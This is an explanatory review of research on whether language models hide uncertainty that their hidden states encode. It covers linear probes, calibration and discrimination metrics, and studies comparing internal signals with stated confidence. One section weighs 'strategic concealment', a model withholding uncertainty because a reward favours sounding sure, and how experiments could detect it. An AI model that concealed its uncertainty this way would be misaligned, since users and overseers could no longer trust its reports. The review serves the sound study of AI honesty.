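# Whether language models learn to conceal uncertainty they internally represent

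## Uncertainty inside a model and uncertainty in its words

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often state wrong answers as firmly as correct ones. Yet researchers can often predict these errors from the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. This raises the question of whether models learn to conceal uncertainty that they represent internally. The question matters to anyone who relies on a model's own account of how sure it is, and to people who look for deliberate dishonesty in AI systems.

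In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-14B, a publicly available model, which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. The model answered York instead of Glasgow and rated its confidence at 85 on a scale of 1 to 100. A simple classifier fitted to the model's internal numbers gave York a 66.5% chance of being right, which is well below 85 but still above one half. The gap can be wider in mathematics. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) found that in 65% of wrong solutions, the model rated its confidence at 4 or more out of 5 while the same kind of classifier put the chance of error above 50%.

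### Tokens, hidden states and probes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Each step therefore has its own set of probabilities, but the whole answer has no single built-in confidence figure. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025), a survey, raises this difficulty at the start.

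The computation runs through a stack of layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers for every token and updates it with information from earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called a **hidden state**. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each hidden state, so the hidden states for a twenty-token answer contain about four million numbers.

A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that reads one property from a hidden state. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a probability:

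p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w the list of weights, b a constant and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. To build a probe for correctness, a researcher runs the model on thousands of questions with known answers, saves a hidden state from each run, marks each answer right or wrong, and fits w and b to predict the mark, without changing the model. Xi and colleagues used about 10,000 trivia questions and took the hidden state at the last token before the answer. If the probe works on new questions, the hidden states contain an **internal uncertainty signal**, meaning information that predicts whether the model's answer is correct.

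Researchers keep probes simple because, as Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) explain in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, a more flexible classifier could reach high accuracy by learning complicated patterns of its own. Its success would then reveal less about how the model represents the property being probed. The choice of property also matters. Goel and colleagues planted wrong intermediate results in chains of arithmetic and fitted a probe to detect them. The probe separated corrupted chains from clean ones almost perfectly, but it was close to useless for predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong. A probe can therefore detect an earlier mistake in the text without measuring uncertainty about the answer.

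A successful probe also doesn't establish that the model uses the information. Researchers test this by **steering**, which means adding a chosen direction (a list of numbers as long as the hidden state) to the hidden states while the model runs and seeing what changes in the output. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this with Google's Gemma 3 27B. They derived directions for high and low confidence and added them at the line break just after the model's answer. The high-confidence direction raised the confidence the model then reported, and the low-confidence direction lowered it.

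### Base models, instruct models and preference training

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. This produces a **base model**, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train the base model further to follow instructions and act as an assistant, which produces an **instruct model**.

A large part of that later work is **preference training**, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answer people prefer. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a **reward model**, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The first model then writes many answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the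 first model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Neither procedure checks whether the confidence an answer expresses matches its accuracy, so preference training is an obvious possible cause when an assistant sounds too sure.

Qwen3-14B is also a reasoning model, meaning that further training has taught it to write out a chain of thought before it answers. This training commonly rewards only a correct final answer. Xi and colleagues note that a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a confident correct answer, and that declining to answer is scored the same as an error.

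### Four places to look for uncertainty

The most direct source of information about a model's uncertainty is its **token probabilities**. High probabilities on every token of an answer can suggest confidence, but they depend on wording as well as content. A model could be certain that the capital of France is Paris and still divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris". Averages over tokens also change with the length of the answer, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out.

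**Agreement among repeated samples** avoids the wording problem. The researcher asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and checks whether the answers have the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement. They put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and then compute the entropy of the groups:

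H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of probability in group c. Ten answers with one meaning give an entropy of 0, however differently they are phrased. Ten answers that divide evenly between two meanings give log 2, or about 0.69. One of their examples is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, to which a model sometimes gives the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. Semantic entropy picks up arbitrary errors of this sort. It misses an error that the model repeats every time, for instance a popular misconception in its training data.

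Reading hidden states with a probe requires only one run of the model, but the researcher needs access to the model's internals and a set of graded answers to train the probe on.

**Stated confidence** is the certainty that a model expresses in its text, whether as a number, a label such as "almost certain", a hedge or a refusal to answer. It is the only one of the four that an ordinary user sees, and it can be remarkably uninformative. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) describes a test of Qwen2-VL, a small model that answers questions about images, under 19 kinds and degrees of image quality. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 throughout, even in dim images where it got only 22% of the answers right. (The "internal confidence" in that paper's comparison comes from token probabilities, not from hidden states.)

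How the question is asked also makes a large difference. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. The three sets of replies barely correlated; the highest correlation between any two was 0.25. This makes it hard to treat any one of them as the model's confidence without saying how the researcher asked for it.

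### Measuring calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. **Calibration** is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of all the answers given at 70%, about 70% should be right. The usual measure is **expected calibration error (ECE)**. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten of equal width, takes the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, with larger bins counting for more:

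ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

where n(b) is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. Suppose a model states 90% for each of ten answers and six are correct. All ten fall into one bin, and the ECE is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30. Perfect calibration gives 0.

**Discrimination** is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is measured here by **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score does not change AUROC. Yuan and colleagues compared versions of all four sources on 200 mathematics problems with one small model, and obtained AUROCs of 0.95 for the probe, 0.82 for agreement among five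 samples, 0.68 for token probabilities and 0.67 for stated confidence.

A score can have low calibration error and still be no help in deciding which answers to check. A forecaster who knows only that the model gets 60% of such questions right would state 60% for each of the same ten answers. The ECE would be 0, but every comparison between a right and a wrong answer would be a tie, so the AUROC would be 0.5.

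The **Brier score** takes account of both qualities. It is the average squared distance between the confidence p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better. For the York answer, the stated 85% incurs a penalty of 0.85², or 0.72, and the probe's 66.5% a penalty of 0.44. Over a whole set of answers the score splits into three parts:

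Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared gap between each confidence level and the accuracy of the answers at that level, averaged over all answers, so lower values are better. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy, so it is higher when the confidence scores separate more accurate groups of answers from less accurate ones. Uncertainty equals a(1 − a), where a is the model's overall accuracy. If six out of ten answers are right, it is 0.24 regardless of the confidence assigned to them.

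| Confidence in ten answers, six of them right | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 30% for each right answer, 20% for each wrong one | 0.50 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

The forecaster in the last row has the worst calibration but perfect discrimination. Someone who knew that it gives 30% to right answers and 20% to wrong ones could change those numbers to 100% and 0% and get a perfect score. No conversion could do this for the other two forecasters, because their numbers contain no information about which answers are right.

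Something close to the constant forecast occurs in real data. Ghosh and colleagues compared signals on 842 questions after adjusting them to the models' accuracy in each setting. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among samples (0.033 against 0.068) because it stayed near the average accuracy. Its resolution was half as large (0.032 against 0.064), and its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147).

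### Three explanations of the gap

Suppose a probe finds a good internal uncertainty signal that the model's stated confidence does not reflect. This could happen in at least three ways, with very different implications for honesty.

**Readout failure** means that the signal exists in the hidden states but the process that writes the answer does not use it. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, uses the term for results like those of Gemma 3 4B, whose stated confidence ranked its trivia answers little better than chance while probes did much better. If this explanation is right, the part of the hidden state that predicts accuracy should have little connection with the part that determines stated confidence. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes could predict both accuracy and stated confidence, but their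 weights pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer (1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation). Readout failure also predicts that the gap will appear in base models, before any preference training, and will stay the same regardless of the model's incentives.

**Learned suppression** means that training makes a model express less uncertainty while the internal signal remains. A natural test is to compare one model before and after preference training on the same questions. If training suppressed uncertainty, a probe should work about as well on both versions, while the later one states higher confidence or hedges less. If probes do markedly worse on the later version, training may have damaged the signal. If the earlier version has an equally large gap between internal and expressed uncertainty, preference training did not create it.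 The comparison is hard to run because base models are poor at answering questions about their confidence. Ghosh and colleagues planned one with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model but had to abandon it because the base version, offered five labels, used essentially two, "certain" and "no idea".

**Strategic concealment** means that a model withholds uncertainty because doing so serves a goal, so its reports change with the incentives. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish cases in which a model "lies" for a reward from the arbitrary errors that their method detects. An experiment could test for concealment by keeping the question and the internal signal fixed while varying the reward for high stated confidence. If stated confidence rises when high confidence is rewarded and falls back when it is not, the strategic explanation becomes more plausible. Variation between contexts would not be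 enough, because preference training could also give a model a habit of sounding sure on some topics and not on others.

Some existing results look strategic but don't establish a motive. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models rated their confidence in an earlier answer and, in a separate step, chose whether to commit to that answer or abstain. Their ratings tracked this choice more closely than they tracked correctness. Ghosh and colleagues scored a similar choice, giving one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing. Under those rules, answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Yet models passed in more than a quarter of the cases where they had stated a confidence of 90 or higher. Stating a high number gained the Qwen models no points, and a weak link between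 the stated number and whatever determines the choice would produce the same inconsistency.

The field's vocabulary can blur this. Yuan and colleagues write that models "conceal" their errors, but they measure how much better a classifier predicts errors from hidden states than from the written text. All three explanations predict this kind of difference. They can also be true together. For example, a model whose stated confidence was poorly connected to its internal signal from the start might then go through preference training that favours assured answers. A before-and-after comparison would then find a gap in the base model and a wider one in the assistant.

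## Predicting a model's errors from its hidden states

Nearly all studies of the internal uncertainty signal follow the same steps, and what a good score means depends on how researchers carry out each one.

### Building a probe

The method starts with questions that have known answers. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used ten datasets, including TriviaQA (trivia questions), a set of maths problems, and WinoBias, which tests whether a model can tell who a pronoun refers to in sentences that invite gender stereotypes. They let four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters answer freely, marked each answer right or wrong, mostly by automatically comparing it with the reference answer, and left out refusals.

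A probe trained on automatic grades also picks up the grader's errors. Ghosh and colleagues checked 200 automatic grades by hand and agreed with 195. In the other five, the grader had marked correct maths answers as wrong because of their formatting. A probe trained on many such labels would partly learn to predict formatting.

The next step is to record hidden states. A 32-layer model that writes a 50-token answer produces 1,600 hidden states along the way, and a probe usually reads only one, so the researcher has to choose a token and a layer. The fitting then looks for the weights w and the constant b that minimise

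loss = −Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

where p = σ(w · h + b) and y, as in the Brier score, is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The sum is large when the probe gives a low probability to what actually happened. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Without a penalty of this kind, a probe with about 4,000 weights and a few thousand questions could fit accidents in the data.

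Finally, the researcher tests the probe on new questions. Careful researchers split the questions into three sets: one to fit the weights, one to choose the layer and one to report the score. Otherwise the best of 32 layers would score well partly by luck. As further checks, Ghosh and colleagues refitted their probes on randomly shuffled labels and fitted probes to the input of the first layer, which at the last token of the prompt contains no information about the particular question. Such a probe should score close to 0.5. In one case it scored 0.63, and they dropped that case from the analysis.

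### Before or after the answer

A model computes the hidden state at the last token of the question before it writes anything. That state can reflect the subject of the question and the model's chances of answering it, but not which answer the model will sample. Suppose a model gets a question right in six out of ten random samples. All ten runs have the same hidden state at the end of the question, so a probe there must give them all the same probability of being right. Its best estimate is 60%, and it cannot separate the six right answers from the four wrong ones.

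A probe that reads a hidden state after the answer can separate right answers from wrong ones, but it may be picking up the plausibility of the text. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, therefore prefer to read the state before the answer. They argue that prediction after the answer is partly reading comprehension. Orgad and colleagues consider predictions from the earlier state inherently inaccurate because they ignore what the model goes on to write. The two groups disagree largely about whether to measure the chance that a model will get a question right or the chance that a particular answer is right.

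Researchers can easily mix up hidden states from before the answer with those from during it. An early version of Ghosh and colleagues' software kept recording after the model had begun to answer, so the hidden states that should have come before the answer included some from output tokens. They fixed the fault and added a test for it.

### Early work

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied both kinds of prediction, calling them P(True) and P(IK). IK stands for "I know".

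After the model writes an answer, it receives the question and answer again with a prompt that asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to option A, so it comes from the output and not from a probe. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. Twenty examples improved the calibration. On short-answer tasks, the model also judged its answers better when the prompt included five of its own sampled answers for comparison. For the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than answers in general.

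Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer to a question, before it answers. They gave the model an additional output that produces one probability at the last token of the question. To train it, they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question with the label "know" and 10 with the label "don't know". On new trivia questions, P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.86. It also depended on information in the prompt. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

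Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model together with the new P(IK) output, so P(IK) differs from the linear probes it is often cited alongside. Its success is good evidence that a model can learn to predict its own errors, but weaker evidence that the hidden states already contained that prediction in a form a simple classifier could read.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier to tell true sentences from false ones using a language model's hidden states, leaving the model itself unchanged. Their dataset had 6,084 sentences, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", on six topics. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, which made it more flexible than a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer of each model, average accuracy was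 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, where guessing would give about 50%. Asking OPT directly, with a few examples in the prompt, gave 54%. When they shuffled the labels at random, the classifier's accuracy on its own training data fell from 86% to 62.5%, which suggests that it had not just memorised sentences.

The title claims more than the experiment showed. In the main test, the models asserted nothing and only read sentences that the researchers had written. The classifier estimated whether a statement was true, not whether a speaker believed it. Azaria and Mitchell themselves describe how a model can, without intending to deceive, produce a falsehood that its later hidden states mark as false. A model generates one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones, so few true continuations are left once it has written "Pluto is the smallest". GPT-4 finished that sentence by calling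 Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, though it is one of the two largest known.

The classifier was at most 64% accurate on 245 sentences that OPT had written, partly because it labelled about 70% of them true. Raising the threshold for "true" brought accuracy to 71%. GPT-4 judged the same sentences with 84% accuracy, so a more knowledgeable model could do better without access to OPT's hidden states.

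### Where in the answer the signal is strongest

Azaria and Mitchell took hidden states from the last token of each sentence. In a longer answer, that token often belongs to an aside. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the correctness of the answer depends on "Hartford". Orgad and colleagues use the term "exact answer" for the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the answer is right. They used a language model to find these tokens, and fitted linear probes there and at several other positions. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

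| What predicts the error | TriviaQA | WinoBias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Probe at the end of the answer | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Lowest output score among the exact answer tokens (no probe) | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

The signal was strong immediately after the question, weakened as the model wrote, peaked at the exact answer, then fell and recovered somewhat towards the end. Middle and later layers usually gave the best results. The improvement from the end of the question to the exact answer was largest in maths, perhaps because the model has done little of the calculation when the question ends.

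Some types of error are much harder to identify from hidden states than others. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of the answers. Probes identified questions that produced more than ten different answers with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.90. For questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. Persistent misconceptions, which semantic entropy misses, are therefore also hard to identify from hidden states.

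Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, investigated where the signal at the exact answer comes from. A language model's attention mechanism carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden state at "Columbia" can depend on the question having asked for the capital of South Carolina. Luo and colleagues fitted probes on 12 models and four factual datasets. They then blocked all later tokens from attending to the question's key words (here, "South Carolina" and "capital") and checked whether the probe's prediction changed. They called a case **question-anchored** if the prediction changed and **answer-anchored** if it did not.

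That rule would divide any set of cases in two, so the follow-up tests matter more. One test replaced the subject of the question with that of another, which should make a correct answer look wrong. The probe's classification changed much more often in question-anchored cases. Another test removed the question and ran the model on the answer alone. The probe's output shifted substantially for question-anchored cases and hardly at all for answer-anchored ones. Blocking attention to randomly chosen words of the question had little effect. These tests support the distinction, although each interferes with the question, as the original sorting did.

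The models knew more about the question-anchored cases, where their accuracy was higher and the subjects were better known. Answer-anchored cases tended to involve obscure subjects. One possible explanation is that the model can check an answer against the question when it has stored the relevant fact, and that otherwise the probe relies on cues in the answer itself. If so, some of the information a probe detects after an answer would also be available to a reader who can't see the hidden states.

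A second probe classified cases by type from the hidden states, with AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.93. Luo and colleagues call this "self-awareness", but a classifier they trained does the sorting. When they adjusted the attention between answer and question according to the predicted type, error detection for Llama 3 8B improved from 0.70 to 0.79 on Natural Questions and from 0.89 to 0.94 on PopQA.

### Question difficulty or self-knowledge

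Some questions are hard for every model, so a probe that recognises them can often predict errors without any information about the particular model. Kadavath and colleagues raised this possibility about P(IK), and it is the main objection to treating a probe's success as evidence that a model "knows" when it is wrong.

Seo and colleagues tested how well question difficulty alone predicts a model's errors. They took a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, too small to store much factual knowledge, and trained a classifier on its representation of each question to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The classifier had no access to Llama's hidden states, yet its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. Such a classifier can use some simple shortcuts. A model may be good at science and bad at history, so the subject of a question helps predict whether the answer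 will be correct. The number of options also helps, because a guess between two options has a 50% chance of being correct.

On ParaRel, a dataset of short factual questions, the encoder scored 0.83 and a classifier on Llama's own hidden states scored 0.89. When Seo and colleagues rearranged the data so that the training and test questions came from different subject areas, the encoder's score dropped to 0.58 and the hidden-state classifier's to 0.70. Shortcuts had inflated both scores, but the hidden-state classifier's advantage grew from 0.06 to 0.13. On a dataset with longer answers, the same change shrank the advantage from 0.15 to 0.07.

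Even this remaining advantage could reflect the difficulty of the questions. Any large model's hidden states might indicate that a name is obscure, while a small encoder's might not. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison, between language models of similar size. For each of three models (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B), they fitted probes to predict its errors from its own hidden states and from those of the other models, all taken at the end of the question. On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave little or no advantage, except for Gemma, which had a clear advantage on factual questions.

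Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding an advantage of using a model's own hidden states to predict its errors. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so information about Llama's chances of being right is usually information about Qwen's as well. They therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own hidden states predicted its errors better than the other models' did in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets. The advantage was small, ranging from 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers, when they added a 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison. It was absent in the early layers and grew with depth, as one would expect if it reflected the retrieval of facts from memory.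 In maths there was no advantage, and on one set of school-level problems the other models' hidden states often predicted errors better.

The test exaggerates the lead on factual questions. When Llama gets a question right and Qwen gets it wrong, any sign of Llama's success in Llama's hidden states pushes the rival probe towards wrongly predicting that Qwen is right too. Information specific to Llama therefore lowers the rival probe's score. The lead is still evidence that hidden states contain model-specific information about correctness, but its size does not measure how much of that information a model has.

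Kadavath and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2022 with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data. Model A's average P(IK), its estimated probability of knowing the answer, was 0.46 on questions that only A answered correctly and 0.41 on questions that only B answered correctly. Model B's average was 0.48 on the questions only B answered correctly and 0.41 on those only A did. They also trained each model to predict both its own errors and the other's. B predicted its own errors better than A did (0.87 against 0.85), but the two models predicted A's errors equally well.

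Both studies tested predictions made before the model answered, so they don't show whether another model that read the same answer could match the higher scores that Orgad and colleagues obtained from hidden states at the exact answer tokens.

### A pre-registered audit

Ghosh and colleagues used a cruder test of difficulty in a pre-registered audit, for which they fixed their hypotheses and success criteria in advance. Five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, each answered six sets of 500 questions, which covered factual knowledge and maths. This gave 30 cells, one for each pairing of model and question set.

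The probes in this audit predicted how much a model's answers disagreed with each other, not whether they were correct. The model answered each question ten times, and the label was whether the answers' semantic entropy was above or below the cell's median. A model that repeated the same wrong answer ten times would count as consistent. The audit's findings about layers therefore don't show when hidden states predict correctness.

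The researchers expected this information to appear in earlier layers for factual questions than for maths. Their planned test, at five depths in each model, only narrowly supported the prediction, with a p-value of 0.052 on a stricter statistical check. They then measured 21 depths and defined the onset as the first depth where the AUROC was at least 0.65 both there and at the next depth. They chose this rule after seeing the first results. On average, the onset came 7% of the way through the layers for factual questions and 28% for maths.

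An onset at 7% is weak evidence that a model registers almost immediately whether it can recall a fact. In 9 of the 11 factual cells that passed the audit's checks, the baseline did at least as well as the probe at the probe's onset layer. The baseline is a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words of the question, ignores their order and gives rare words more weight. At its best layer, the probe beat the baseline in all 11 cells, by between 0.04 and 0.13. But cells were included only if the probe beat the baseline at some depth, and choosing the best of 21 depths favors the probe.

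On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the word-based classifier scored between 0.50 and 0.63, and the probe beat it at the onset layer in all four cells. The probe evidently detects something that word counts don't capture. Given what Ashuach and colleagues found in maths, this may be the structure of the problem rather than anything specific to the model.

The audit's plan required a correlation of at least 0.60 between any two of the three ways of asking for confidence, but no pair came close. One likely reason is that 13,121 of the 15,000 numerical replies were 90 or higher, so they varied little.

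Expected calibration error (ECE) was also misleading for the probe. On the 842 questions where it had been misleading for stated confidence, the probe's ECE was 0.034, almost the same as that of stated confidence. But the probe's resolution was over 60% higher than that of stated confidence, at 0.052, and its Brier score was better, at 0.152.

Differences in difficulty can also make two signals appear to agree. Across the test questions, raw stated confidence and the probe's output had a correlation of 0.09. After the researchers adjusted each signal to the accuracy in its cell, the correlation rose to 0.83, mostly because both signals now reflected differences in difficulty between cells. The audit is limited to one family of small models and 100 test questions per cell.

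### Transfer to new tasks and to a model's own text

Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of error rather than one universal signal. If the signal were universal, a probe trained on trivia should also work on maths. They trained probes on each of their ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most scored above 0.5, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of a universal signal, but the probes rarely did better than the model's output probabilities, which need no training. Transfer was better between tasks that call on similar skills, for instance from one set of factual questions to another.

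P(IK) had also transferred unevenly, even though its training changed the whole model. After training on trivia alone, it reached an AUROC of 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.69 on writing code and 0.61 on guessing the last word of a passage. Training on all four tasks raised the code score to 0.88 and the last-word score to 0.85. A probe's score on familiar questions is therefore a poor guide to its performance in open-ended use, where the mix of tasks is unknown.

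Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, examined a different kind of transfer, from sentences researchers compose to text the model writes. They first reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's results almost exactly. When they then replaced the random false sentences with false sentences the model rated as likely text, the best average accuracy fell from 83% to 77% for Llama 2 7B and from 71% to about 65% for OPT.

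For the hardest test, they had each model answer TriviaQA questions ten times and kept only the questions it got right about half the time. They trained the classifier on answers to questions from some quiz websites and tested it on answers to questions from another. Average accuracy was between 55% and 59%, depending on the model and layer, and adjusting the threshold did not help. This was an unusually strict test of whether hidden states distinguish right from wrong answers, because each question supplied both kinds and a classifier could therefore gain almost nothing by recognising hard questions.

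The classifier's result may also understate the signal, because the classifier read the last token, where Orgad and colleagues found a weaker signal than at the exact answer. The dataset consists of answers without their questions, and if the models read them that way, the question-anchored signal was missing. Orgad and colleagues included the question in the prompt and probed at the exact answer, and they could then pick out correct answers from 30 samples for the same question. This bears on whether models have factual knowledge that their answers do not show.

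Question difficulty cannot explain that selection result, because all 30 answers are to the same question. Together with the small lead that Ashuach and colleagues found on factual questions, it is the best evidence here that hidden states contain more than a measure of how hard a question is. The evidence does not extend to maths questions before the model answers, where other models' hidden states predict its errors just as well as its own. It also does not show that a single error signal works across tasks. A probe at the end of a question can reach a high AUROC even if the model has almost no information about its own chances beyond what can be inferred from the question. A researcher would have to rule this out before arguing that a model conceals what it knows about an answer.

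## Whether the hidden states hold more than the output shows

To show that a model's hidden states hold more information about its errors than its output does, a researcher has to compare a probe of those states with the best predictor built from the output. A probe that predicts errors isn't enough by itself, because the output may contain the same information in the probabilities of the answer tokens, in the model's reply when someone asks it to check its answer, or in the text of the answer.

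### A definition of hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a definition that builds this comparison in. Take a question and a set of plausible answers, some right and some wrong, and let a scoring method give each answer a number. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that method, is

K = (right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right-wrong pairs)

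An external score may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score may also use its hidden states. K measures how well a score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. It resembles an AUROC calculated within each question, so identifying which questions are hard doesn't raise it. A model has **hidden knowledge** of a set of facts if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

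Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), which comes from asking the model whether the answer is correct. Their internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden states for the question and answer together.

One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives Gemma 2 9B's scores for six candidate answers. Two are right and four are wrong, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

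| Candidate | Correct | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

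Generation probability ranks "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none. P(True) orders five of the eight pairs correctly, not counting its tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". The probe orders all eight correctly, so its K, the share of pairs ordered correctly, is 60% higher than that of P(True). Yet the probe gives "Volvo Buses" less than an even chance of being right and "Volvo" only 8%. K depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can have a perfect K even if it scores every answer as more likely wrong than right.

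The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the reference answer if it was missing, and had another language model grade them all. The probe had a higher average K than the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was the best external score every time, so the models could often verify an answer they were unlikely to generate.

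In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9%, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it. The figure was still 7.2% when counting only questions where no correct answer had appeared in any wording and the reference answer had a probability below 1%. The probe is unlikely to rank the reference answer first by luck when there are many candidates, and the spouse questions had more than 200 each on average.

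These cases limit the gain from sampling many answers and using the probe to choose one. That procedure raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%.

### Stated confidence is an easy baseline to beat

Gekhman and colleagues also asked the models to rate each answer numerically, but dropped this method because the ratings performed poorly. Many other studies compare a probe only with such ratings.

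*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) measures how closely a model's stated confidence follows the probability it assigns to its answer. The study tested 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight tasks with a fixed set of options. The average correlation across individual questions was 0.135. The correlation was 0.48 when both measures were first averaged over each combination of task, model and prompt. A model may therefore state higher confidence on tasks where its probabilities are higher, while its stated confidence gives little indication of which individual answers have a high probability.

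The instruct models' stated confidence was worse calibrated than the base models', with an average ECE of 0.287 against 0.191. But it correlated slightly more with their answer probabilities, averaging 0.172 against 0.118, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. This is consistent with later training raising the ratings without disconnecting them from the probabilities. Differences in the prompts may also have affected the comparison. The base models saw two worked examples that included confidence scores, while the instruct models received instructions about the format, and Zhang and colleagues found that the scores in such examples affect the ratings.

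They describe stated confidence as a lossy channel, because a rating of 9 out of 10 for nearly every answer hides differences in probability. Models with more varied ratings tended to have a higher correlation between ratings and probabilities, but their ratings were also further from the probabilities in value. Adding praise, criticism or irrelevant remarks to the prompt raised stated confidence and weakened its link with the probabilities.

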